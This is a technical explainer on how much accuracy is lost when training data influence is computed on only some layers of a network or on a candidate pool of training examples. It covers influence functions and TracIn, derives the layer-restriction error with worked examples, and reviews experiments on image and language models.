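# Computing training data influence on part of a network or part of the training set: what accuracy is lost

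## Training data influence, its cost and how a shortcut is judged

Training data influence measures how much a single training example changed a machine learning model's behaviour on a particular input. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its loss (a score for how wrong its outputs are) is low across the training set. Given a trained model and a query, which is a test example or model output of interest, an influence method scores each training example by how much it helped or hurt the model on that query.

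Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used influence scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Before training, they removed 20 young children who had not been readmitted, which left four young children in the data, three of whom had been. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. It was hard to identify the cause from the coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a child. But the influence scores for one misclassified child showed that each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example.

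The full influence calculation uses every parameter and every training example, which for a large network takes more compute than most people have. Practitioners therefore often compute influence for only a few layers, or only for training examples that look similar to the query. How much accuracy they lose depends on what they want the scores to measure.

### From leave-one-out retraining to a formula

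Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's effect directly by deleting the example, retraining the model, and comparing the loss on the query before and after. Doing this for every example in a training set of 55,000 takes 55,000 runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang took from robust statistics, replace the retraining with a derivative.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of all the examples cancel out. (An example's gradient is the vector saying how its loss changes as each parameter changes.) Now give one example, with gradient r, a little extra weight ε. The parameters shift until the curvature of the training loss balances the new push, which happens when H × shift = −εr, so the shift is −εH⁻¹r. Removing the example from a set of n amounts to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient q turns it into a change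 in the query's loss. Removal therefore raises that loss by roughly 1/n times

influence = qᵀ H⁻¹ r

Here, a positive score means the example was helpful. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front of the score, as do Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so helpful examples have negative scores in both papers.

The factor r is large for examples that the model fits badly, which is why outliers and wrong labels can have so much influence. Without H, the score would be the dot product of q and r, which is positive whenever a training step that helps on one example also helps on the other. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction and how the parameters interact. Its inverse gives less weight to directions that the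 rest of the training data constrain tightly and more weight to directions they constrain loosely. Koh and Liang show the effect with a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the query's label looked helpful and every image with the other label looked harmful, but including H⁻¹ showed that many images with the query's label were harmful. Because H includes interactions between parameters, leaving some parameters out can also change what the remaining ones contribute to the score.

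### TracIn: influence without the Hessian

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows the training run instead of using the Hessian. Each time training uses an example, the loss on the query changes slightly, and TracIn adds up these changes to score the example. In the ideal version, with one example per update, the scores of all training examples sum exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

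Nobody can record every step for every future query, so the practical version works from checkpoints, copies of the parameters that engineers save during training:

TracIn = Σ ηᵢ (qᵢ · rᵢ)

Here qᵢ and rᵢ are the two gradients at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the training step size around that point. Replacing the true change in loss with a dot product loses little accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the two for single training steps. Using gradients from selected checkpoints alone is a greater concern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this may harm accuracy, and Garima and colleagues found that the choice of checkpoints matters. In a version of CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph set, with deliberately wrong labels, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs using the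 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks using the 150th.

TracIn also measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. If a training example has an exact copy in the data, deleting one of the two changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives it a score near zero. TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it, so the two methods can give different scores even when both are computed correctly.

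### Two costs and two shortcuts

Forming H takes on the order of np² operations for n examples and p parameters, and inverting it takes another p³. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 examples, so this would take about 4 trillion operations, which is manageable. With a hundred million parameters, p³ alone is 10²⁴, and H has 10¹⁶ entries to store. Koh and Liang avoid forming H. They solve for H⁻¹q once per query, using only products of H with a vector, and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

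That still leaves a gradient to compute for every training example. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, treats storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck from the curvature. TracIn doesn't use H, but it has to compute the gradients again at each checkpoint.

Layer-restricted influence reduces p by taking q, r and H only from chosen layers and treating all other parameters as fixed. If those layers hold 1% of the parameters, np² falls by a factor of ten thousand and p³ by a factor of a million. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the choice of layers becomes one more setting to tune, and that a single layer can give different estimates from the whole model.

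A candidate pool reduces n, the number of training examples to score. A quick search first picks, say, the thousand training examples whose internal representations are closest to the query's (its k nearest neighbours, or kNN), or those that share the most words with it. Only these get an influence score.

Estimating H on a random sample of the data is a much milder shortcut than scoring only a candidate pool. H is an average over training examples, so a random sample estimates it without bias, and examples outside the sample still receive scores. Koh and Liang got accurate results on MNIST from ten repeats of 5,000 random draws each. A single repeat was noisier but still found the most influential examples. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Data Pruning for Pretraining Biological Foundation Models at Scale*, likewise estimated curvature on a small random subset of biological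 sequences and used it to score training sequences outside that subset. They also kept only the diagonal of an approximate H, which reduced the computation from Mp² + p³ to Mp for a subset of M sequences but ignored how parameters interact.

No later step can recover an influential example that is missing from the candidate pool, but similar examples can take its place in the Hessian sample. Some studies use one sample for both purposes. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) drew 5 million sentences at random for their grammar experiments and used them both to fit the curvature and to supply the sentences they scored.

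### Three things "accurate" can mean

Researchers judge a shortcut by how closely it reproduces the full influence score, how well it predicts what retraining would do, or how useful it is for some task. A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the others.

**Agreement with full influence.** The usual measure is the correlation between the shortcut's scores and the full influence scores, using either their values (Pearson) or their ranks (Spearman). But most users look only at the top of the list, and a correlation over thousands of nearly irrelevant examples can be high even when the top ten are wrong. For a candidate pool, the natural measure is recall at m, the share of the m examples with the highest full influence that the pool contains. If 80 of the top 100 are in the pool, recall at 100 is 0.8. As long as the full formula is used to score the examples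 in the pool, the only possible error is that the pool leaves out influential examples. Both measures require computing full influence at least once, if only on a model small enough to allow it.

**Agreement with retraining.** In a removal test, researchers delete the examples that a method ranks as most influential, retrain, and measure the change on the query, usually against the effect of deleting random examples. The test removes many examples together, while the formula describes an infinitesimal change to one. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, checked how much this matters for logistic regression. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training set, and compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect. The rank correlation was between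 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a wide margin. There is also no theoretical guarantee that the ordering will hold elsewhere. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improved the correlation in linear models with a second-order correction. These results don't establish how well predicted and actual effects agree in deep networks.

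Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a broader test, the linear datamodeling score. It goes as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each. Between 100 and 500 models are enough in practice.
2. For each subset, add up the influence scores of its members. The sum is the prediction for the query's output under that model.
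3. Take the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, and average it over queries.

Because the score compares only ranks, it cannot detect predictions that are uniformly too small. It also uses every training example's influence score, which is awkward for a candidate pool because examples outside the pool have no scores and have to be assigned zeros.

A shortcut can be judged by how useful it is for a task, most often finding planted errors. Researchers flip the labels of, for example, 10% of the training examples, then rank all examples by self-influence, the influence of an example on itself. A mislabelled example should rank high because few other examples teach the model its wrong label, so the model's fit to that label depends heavily on the example itself. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random planted error ranks above a random clean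 example, and guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is the share of errors among the examples ranked up to and including each planted error, averaged over all planted errors. Guessing gives about 0.1 when a tenth of the labels are wrong, and clean examples near the top of the list lower the score most.

Garima and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10. TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of its ranking, and influence functions found fewer than half. Both methods used only the last layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much that restriction hurt either one. In MNIST results that Mucsányi and colleagues reprint, TracIn with ten checkpoints reached an AUC of 0.997 and an average precision of 0.987, compared with 0.989 and 0.950 for influence functions on the full network. When a score does better than full influence at a task, close agreement with full influence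 is evidently not the reason.

Finding planted errors is a narrow task. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential examples are related to the behaviour in question, which is closer to what people expect of them. They removed all sentences with a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, from a language model's training text. They retrained the model to confirm that those sentences were necessary for the behaviour, then checked whether influence scores on the original model ranked them highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the property. How often they did varied with the property, the model's size and the influence method.

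### Full influence is an approximation too

The formula assumes that training ended at the exact minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. This is rarely true of neural networks, and when it isn't, H may have no usable inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such repairs move the result away from the leave-one-out effect that the formula was meant to estimate. They add that the effect itself varies considerably with the randomness of retraining.

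Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for logistic regression on MNIST. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not finished converging, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. Mucsányi and colleagues give that figure less weight because the points form two groups that together follow the trend, and they see little correlation within each group. Later experiments on deeper networks found even weaker agreement. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) is a theoretical study of the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced. It finds that one of the method's steps, treating the model as linear in its parameters, adds substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones.

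Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that retraining is the wrong comparison when only the finished model is available. Instead, they train the finished model a little longer, with and without a given example, and take the difference on the query as the model's sensitivity to that example. They averaged over 100 random orderings of the data. They tested small networks on four tabular datasets, an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT on film-review sentiment, leaving out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time. They compared the results with gradient-based scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

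Plain gradient dot products, which are equivalent to TracIn using only the last checkpoint, generally agreed best with further training at its start and less as it went on. Influence functions agreed more steadily but never matched the dot products' peak. All methods did markedly worse on the image and text models than on the tabular ones. Yet further training itself did best on the text model when Wei and colleagues tested whether it could find wrong labels they had planted, with an AUC of 0.995 on the sentiment data compared with 0.758 and 0.627 on two of the tabular datasets.

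In an appendix, Wei and colleagues also compared the gradient-based scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch on two small regression datasets, and found almost no correlation. Even a layer-restricted score that matched full influence perfectly on those datasets would have been almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

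## What each shortcut leaves out: derivation and worked examples

The gap between a layer-restricted score and full influence has an exact formula, which we can use to work out when the gap matters. There is no equally general formula for the influence missed by scoring only a candidate pool, but for a network's last layer, a short calculation shows which influential examples a similarity search is likely to miss.

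### The error from dropping layers

Split the parameters into the kept ones, S, and the dropped ones, T. Each gradient then has two parts, q_S and q_T for the query and r_S and r_T for the training example. The Hessian has four blocks: H_SS and H_TT hold the curvature within each group, while H_ST and its transpose H_TS hold the interactions between the groups. The layer-restricted score uses only one of them:

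restricted influence = q_Sᵀ H_SS⁻¹ r_S

Full influence needs x = H⁻¹r, which is the solution of Hx = r. In blocks, this is a pair of equations:

H_SS x_S + H_ST x_T = r_S

H_TS x_S + H_TT x_T = r_T

Gallier (2010), in *Notes on the Schur Complement*, solves such a pair the way one solves simultaneous equations at school, by eliminating one unknown. The first equation gives x_S = H_SS⁻¹(r_S − H_ST x_T). Putting this into the second leaves

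C x_T = r_T − H_TS H_SS⁻¹ r_S, where C = H_TT − H_TS H_SS⁻¹ H_ST

Mathematicians call C the Schur complement of H_SS. Solving for x_T and x_S and multiplying by the query's gradient gives

full influence = q_Sᵀ H_SS⁻¹ r_S + (q_T − H_TS H_SS⁻¹ q_S)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r_T − H_TS H_SS⁻¹ r_S)

The first term is the restricted score and the second is its error. The explicit block inverse in *What Is the Schur Complement of a Matrix?* (2023) leads to the same expression.

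Suppose the training example gets a little extra weight, and at first only the kept parameters may move. As they settle at their new best values, they also change the slope of the training loss along the dropped parameters, because the two groups interact. The last bracket in the error is the slope that remains there, which is the example's leftover gradient. The first bracket, the query's leftover gradient, gives the change in the query's loss when the dropped parameters move and the kept ones readjust. C is the curvature along the dropped parameters after that readjustment. Stanford's lecture slides *matrix facts* derive it by completing the square.

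The error is zero if either leftover gradient is zero, or if the two are orthogonal after weighting by C⁻¹. It can be nonzero even when the query has no gradient on the dropped parameters (q_T = 0), because the query's leftover gradient still includes the part that comes through H_TS. If the two groups of parameters don't interact (H_ST = 0), the error is q_Tᵀ H_TT⁻¹ r_T, the score that the dropped layers would have contributed.

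The same algebra applies when H is not the exact Hessian. As *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) describes, researchers usually compute an approximation called the Gauss-Newton Hessian, plus damping, at parameters that may not have converged. Heavy damping makes the interactions matter less, but the dropped layers' own contribution remains.

### A worked example with two parameters

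If a model has two parameters, with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and a query gradient of (1, 1), and we keep only the first, then H_SS = 2 and the restricted score is r_S/2. C is 2 − 1/2 = 3/2, and the query's leftover gradient is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The error is therefore (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3 of the training example's leftover gradient, which is r_T − r_S/2.

| Training gradient | Restricted influence | Error term | Full influence |
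|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| (1, −1) | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The restricted score ranks an example with no influence equal to one of the two most influential examples, and it ranks the other most influential example last. It predicts that removing (1, −1) would raise the query's loss, but full influence predicts no change.

An error that adds the same amount to every training example's score, or multiplies every score by the same positive number, would not change the ranking. The order of two examples reverses when the error favours the lower-scored one by more than the gap between their restricted scores. Here (1, −1) leads (0, 2) by 1/2 on restricted influence, but the error terms favour (0, 2) by 7/6, so their order reverses.

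Self-influence is the special case in which the query is the training example itself, so the two leftover gradients are equal. Gallier shows that C is positive definite whenever H is, so the error cannot be negative. Dropping layers therefore never raises self-influence, but it can lower it by very different amounts for different examples. In the two-parameter model, (0, 2) has the highest self-influence of the three, 8/3, but its restricted self-influence is 0. If examples were ranked by restricted self-influence to find mislabelled ones, a mislabelled example with this gradient would come last.

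### When "full" influence already ignores interactions

Many methods for large models already ignore interactions between layers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, and Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, write influence as a sum over layers, each with its own Hessian. A layer-restricted score is then part of that sum, and the error is the sum of the terms for the omitted layers.

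TracIn, which uses no Hessian, also splits into a sum over layers, but dropping layers can distort its ranking of examples just as badly. In the worked example, the plain dot products are 2, 0 and 2 with both parameters, and 1, 1 and 0 with only the first. Vitel and Chhabra see a risk in summing over layers, because opposing contributions can cancel and hide an example's effect. For the gradient (1, −1), however, the cancellation is correct, because the full influence is also zero.

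The layer-by-layer sum has its own error. If the query's gradient is instead (1, 0) and the training gradient is (0, 2), they have no nonzero entry in common, so the layer-by-layer sum is 0, but the full calculation gives −2/3. The training example moves the second parameter, the first readjusts in response, and the query's loss rises. A study that uses a layer-by-layer score as its standard of full influence cannot detect this kind of error.

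Schioppa and colleagues (2021) raise the same problem more generally in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*. Keeping only some directions in parameter space causes errors when H maps a kept direction partly outside their span. If the kept directions are the parameters of whole layers, this happens whenever H_TS isn't zero. They therefore choose directions that combine parameters from across the network and whose span H maps approximately into itself.

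### Frozen parameters and ignored parameters

The error formula assumes that training changed the parameters in T. Engineers often freeze part of a network, holding those parameters constant while training the rest. If T is frozen, retraining without one example would not change it, so x_T = 0 in the derivation. Only the first equation then applies, and the restricted score equals the full score.

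If training had moved only the first parameter in the worked example, the correct scores would therefore be 1/2, 1/2 and 0. When training moved both parameters, these scores instead describe what retraining would do with the second parameter fixed at its final value.

The number of parameters in the calculation doesn't show which case applies. In *FASTIF*, a paper on speeding up influence functions, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) used about 14.7 million of the 110 million parameters in BERT-base, a language model. They had frozen its first nine layers before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, so leaving those layers out lost no accuracy in tracing the effect of the fine-tuning data.

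Other studies leave out layers that did change during training. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers usually compute influence on the last layer only, and that this choice is often visible only in their code. They argue that last-layer scores cancel one another out, but they limit the argument to models in which training updated every layer and note that it may not apply when only the last layer is fine-tuned. Vitel and Chhabra dispute the claim that the scores cancel out.

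Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way of freezing nearly all of a network, leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to the output of chosen linear layers. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) gives the correction as αBAx, where x is the layer's input, A and B are thin matrices and α is a fixed scale. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the original weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

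If fine-tuning trains only the parameters in A and B, influence computed on all of them is full influence for that stage. *Influcoder* (2026) restricts its gradients to adapter parameters, although it also replaces the dot product with cosine similarity so that examples with large gradients don't dominate. Vitel and Chhabra point out that DataInf, a fast approximation to the inverse Hessian, becomes more accurate as the number of parameters falls, so it suits LoRA, which trains few parameters.

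Using only some of the adapters brings the error back, because it ignores other parameters that were also trainable. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after LoRA fine-tuning on a set of artworks. The experiment split the adapter parameters into 128 groups by their position in the network and computed a linear datamodeling score from each group's gradients alone. Some groups predicted the outputs of retrained models well, while others, particularly in the shallower blocks, contributed very little.

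Freezing also has no bearing on where the frozen weights came from. They carry the effects of the pretraining data, and influence on the adapters cannot trace those effects. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, extended the formula to cover them. Suppose that pretraining produced T, and that fine-tuning then held T fixed and trained S. Giving a pretraining example extra weight shifts T, and the resulting change in the query's loss is

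(q_T − H_TS H_SS⁻¹ q_S)ᵀ × (shift in T)

where H is now the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The bracket is the query's leftover gradient again. Its first part is the direct effect of different frozen weights, and its second is the effect of S settling somewhere else because T has changed. For the fine-tuning data, then, leaving out T costs nothing, but for the pretraining data everything depends on it.

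If fine-tuning updates T as well, this formula no longer applies. On a strongly convex loss, fine-tuning would reach the same final weights from any starting weights, so the pretraining data would have no influence. But deep networks stay near their starting point, so Chen and colleagues model fine-tuning with a small penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, which makes the final weights depend on the pretrained ones. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) uses a similar constraint to trace the outputs of fine-tuned language models to pretraining data.

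### What a similarity search leaves out

The final linear layer of a classifier can show which training examples a candidate pool should keep. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers a, called its representation, and the final layer multiplies a by a weight matrix to get one score per class. The prediction error e is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, which are 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest.

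With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weight that connects entry j of the representation to class k is e_k × a_j. Multiplying the query's gradient by the training example's, entry by entry, and adding up over all j and k gives

gradient dot product = (e_query · e_train) × (a_query · a_train)

The first factor is the product of the prediction errors and the second is the similarity of the representations. Yeh and colleagues show that influence functions, TracIn and representer points all have this general form, with terms for how sensitive the loss is to each output and a term for similarity.

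A kNN pool depends only on the similarity. Suppose the query's representation is (1, 0), and ignore the query's own error, which is the same for every candidate. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each training example's error as a single number:

- A close neighbour at (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.9. The model fits it almost perfectly, with an error of 0.01, so it scores 0.009.
- An example farther away at (0.5, 0.5) has a similarity of 0.5. The model gets it badly wrong, with an error of 0.9, so it scores 0.45.

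The farther example is 50 times as influential, but a pool of one keeps only the close neighbour. The farther example would be the more influential of the two with any error above 0.018. A well-trained model has small errors on most of its training data, so many of a query's nearest neighbours are likely to have little influence on it.

An example that the model fits exactly has no influence, however similar it is. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) proves this for squared-error, logistic and Poisson regression. In these models, an example's influence equals the effect of slightly changing its target value on the predictions, multiplied by its remaining error. If that error is zero, so is the influence, even if changing the target would move the predictions a lot.

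The Hessian also changes which examples count as similar. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang derive the same product of errors, but with H⁻¹ between the two inputs. The representations (1, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) have a dot product of 0.5, but with H⁻¹ from the worked example between them, the product is −1/6. If both examples have the same label, the training example changes from helpful to harmful. A pool of nearest neighbours doesn't account for this either.

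The final representation also doesn't capture similarity in earlier layers. Yu and colleagues use the fact that, at one position in a text, the weight gradient of any linear layer is the product of the layer's input and the error signal passed back to its output. Each layer therefore has its own input similarity and its own error signal. Two examples can have very different final representations and still share a large gradient component in an early layer.

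The error factor is part of full influence, but it isn't always useful. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and Yu and colleagues note that the cross-entropy gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model has learned a fact so well that p = 0.99, the token that states the fact contributes only a hundredth of what it would without this factor. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented facts, with 50 documents for each fact and many decoys worded like the queries, then measured what share of a fact's 50 documents ranked in the top 50. The share was 1% with gradient dot products and 35% with the 1 − p factor removed. It rose to 100% when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

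Those results concern finding the documents that state a fact, which is a different goal from reproducing full influence. They also don't support using a pool based on similarity, since ranking documents by the similarity of their final-layer representations did poorly in every setting Yu and colleagues tried.

Searching for similar gradients instead of similar representations could remedy this, but it requires the heavy computation that the pool was supposed to avoid. Schioppa and colleagues consider storing H⁻¹r for every training example. Each new query would then take little computation, but building the search index would require calculating H⁻¹r for the whole training set in advance.

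### Why the pool limits whatever scoring follows

Every example in the final list comes from the pool, so if R is the set of the m examples with the highest full influence, the list can contain no more of R than the pool does. Better scoring can improve the order within the pool, but it cannot raise recall above the pool's. *LUCid* (2026), a paper on personalising language models with a user's past conversations, proves the same bound for search systems that retrieve candidates and then rerank them.

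Pool size also limits recall, because a pool of k examples can contain at most k of the top m. A random pool of k drawn from n examples has an expected recall of k/n, which is about 0.3% for 1,000 out of 390,000. A similarity search is worth running only if it beats that figure. On a training set of roughly that size, Guo and colleagues measured recall of close to 60% with a pool of 50,000, where random choice would give about 15%.

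The only way around the limit is to search again. *ReFIT* (2023) does this for document search by using the reranker's scores to adjust the query's representation before a second search. The paper points out that reranking 125 candidates can't raise recall in the top 100 above the recall of all 125. On a standard collection of search tasks, the 125 candidates had a recall of 68.9%. The second search reached 69.2% with only 100 results, a small gain that no reranker could have achieved from the original candidates.

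Low recall is sometimes acceptable. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) notes that a search filter can miss many relevant documents without hurting the final score much, if relevant documents are plentiful and only the top few results count. The same applies to influence when hundreds of training examples teach the model the same thing and the user wants to see a few of them.

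Scoring only a pool of training examples doesn't work when the user needs a score for every example. Schioppa and colleagues warn that a pool is not enough for finding mislabelled data, and that it could also lead people to blame the wrong examples for a model's mistakes. That risk is greatest when few examples are responsible. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, a pool without the four young children would have contained nothing that explained the error as well.

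## Image classifiers: retraining only the last layer

Computing influence on an image network's last layer goes back at least to Koh and Liang, who used Inception v3, a large pretrained network, to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. Freezing a pretrained network was already common in computer vision, and they froze every layer except the top one, so training amounted to logistic regression on fixed features. Because the other layers were frozen, leaving them out of the influence calculation did not reduce its accuracy.

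Koh and Liang also had some evidence that these scores predicted the effects of retraining. A variant of influence estimates how changing a training image's pixels would affect the loss on a test image. They used it to alter one training image, too slightly for a person to notice, in the direction that should most raise the loss on a chosen test image. They then retrained the top layer, and repeated both steps 100 times. This flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. Altering ten training images for each test image flipped all but one of the 591 predictions.

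When training has changed every layer, influence scores computed on the last layer describe only the effect of retraining that layer. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measured how much that effect differs from the effect of retraining the whole network.

### Measuring memorisation by retraining

Feldman and Zhang were testing a theory that networks have to memorise rare training examples to do well on similar rare test examples. They defined how far a network memorises training example i as

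memorisation = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. This is self-influence measured by actual retraining, in accuracy instead of loss. A photograph with a wrong label typically scores close to 1. Influence on a test image has the same definition, with "correct on the test image" in place of "correct on i".

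Retraining without each of 50,000 images in turn would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 copies of ResNet50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They trained each copy on a random 70% of the training images, so any given image was used to train about 2,800 networks and left out for about 1,200. An image's score is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. They used the same 4,000 networks to score every image.

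They found 18,099 images with a memorisation score above 0.25, more than a third of the training set. They also found 1,015 high-influence pairs of training and test images. In each pair, a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They confirmed this influence by removing all the training images in these pairs and retraining, which lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72.1% to 45.4%.

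### The same experiment on the last layer

To save time, Feldman and Zhang then trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and stored the output of its second-to-last layer for each image. For each random 70% subset, they trained only a new linear layer on these stored outputs, starting from random weights. This cut training time by a factor of 720. The last layer has more than 200,000 parameters, so a large share of the memorisation could plausibly have happened there.

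Only 38 images now had a memorisation score above 0.25. There were still 457 pairs with influence above 0.15, but most showed no visual similarity, whereas the pairs from the full experiment usually looked alike.

This happens because the stored representations came from a network trained on every image, including those later "removed". When that network learned a mislabelled photograph, it moved the photograph's representation close to those of other images with the same label. A new linear layer trained without the photograph will therefore still give it the wrong label. If the probability of that label is nearly 1 whether or not the layer was trained on the photograph, the memorisation score is about 0, although retraining the whole network might give a score of 1.

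The test accuracies support this explanation. The original network, trained on all the data, reached 75.9%. Retraining the whole network on 70% of the data lowered this to 72.3%. Retraining only the last layer on 70% gave 75.8%, so the representation still kept almost all the benefit of the missing images.

### What this implies for last-layer gradients

Last-layer influence is meant to estimate the effect of the kind of retraining Feldman and Zhang did, where the last layer changes and the representation stays fixed. A more accurate Hessian would only bring the score closer to the result of that retraining, which misses most of the memorisation.

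The fall from 18,099 images to 38 does not show that the ranking is equally bad, because both counts depend on a fixed threshold and people who use influence scores mostly care about the order. If retraining only the last layer shrank every effect by the same factor, almost no image would pass the threshold but the order would stay the same. Feldman and Zhang found large discrepancies in which pairs passed various thresholds and in the estimates themselves, but they did not report a rank correlation. The lack of visual similarity is even weaker evidence of a bad ranking, because some of the training images that most helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish were of dogs. The experiment covers only one architecture and one dataset, and a later result on a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, suggests the opposite.

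Scores that use earlier checkpoints may avoid part of the problem. Before a network memorises a wrong label, its error on that example is large and its representation has not yet moved to fit the label. This could be why TracIn found far more of the wrong labels than influence functions, which use only the final parameters, in Garima and colleagues' last-layer test on CIFAR-10.

The influence formula also has an error of its own, even if the last layer is the only one that training changes. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, work it out for linear regression. Let e be the model's remaining error on an example and h its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that says how far the example's own target value determines its prediction. Removing the example raises the loss on it by

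actual change = e²(2h − h²)/(1 − h)²

while influence predicts 2e²h. With h = 0.1, the prediction is about 85% of the actual change. With h = 0.9, the prediction is 1.8e² and the actual change is 99e². The underestimate is worst for examples whose representations are unlike all the others. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes multiplying each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), which takes almost no extra time. That would raise the prediction at h = 0.9 to 18e², which is still far too low.

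### Full influence in deep networks

Full influence is often a poor predictor of retraining too. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared its predictions with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. To save time, they removed the example and continued training from the finished parameters instead of starting from scratch.

The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, for which computing the exact Hessian was feasible. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the predicted parameter changes were particularly poor in networks deeper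 than five layers.

For larger networks, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The rank correlations for networks with weight decay were:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
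| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each number comes from a single test image, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest networks to ResNet50 is large. Without weight decay, the correlation for ResNet18 on the highest-loss image fell to 0.11 on MNIST but rose to 0.69 on CIFAR-10.

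On CIFAR-100, the rank correlation for ResNet18 was 0.11 over several test images. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues tried two test images, and both correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was unreliable at that scale, since two more passes through the training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

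Basu and colleagues did not test the last layer separately, so we can't tell from their results whether computing influence for that layer alone would have improved or worsened the predictions.

### Replies to the fragility result

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* traces the mismatch to five sources. Three of them are differences between what influence describes and what retraining from scratch does:

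- Influence starts from the finished network, while retraining starts from the original random weights.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their finished values.
- Influence leaves out any further learning from the other examples, which retraining includes if the original network had not converged.

The other two sources are calculation errors from extrapolating linearly and approximating the inverse Hessian. In experiments on tasks from regression to language modelling, the first three sources accounted for most of the mismatch.

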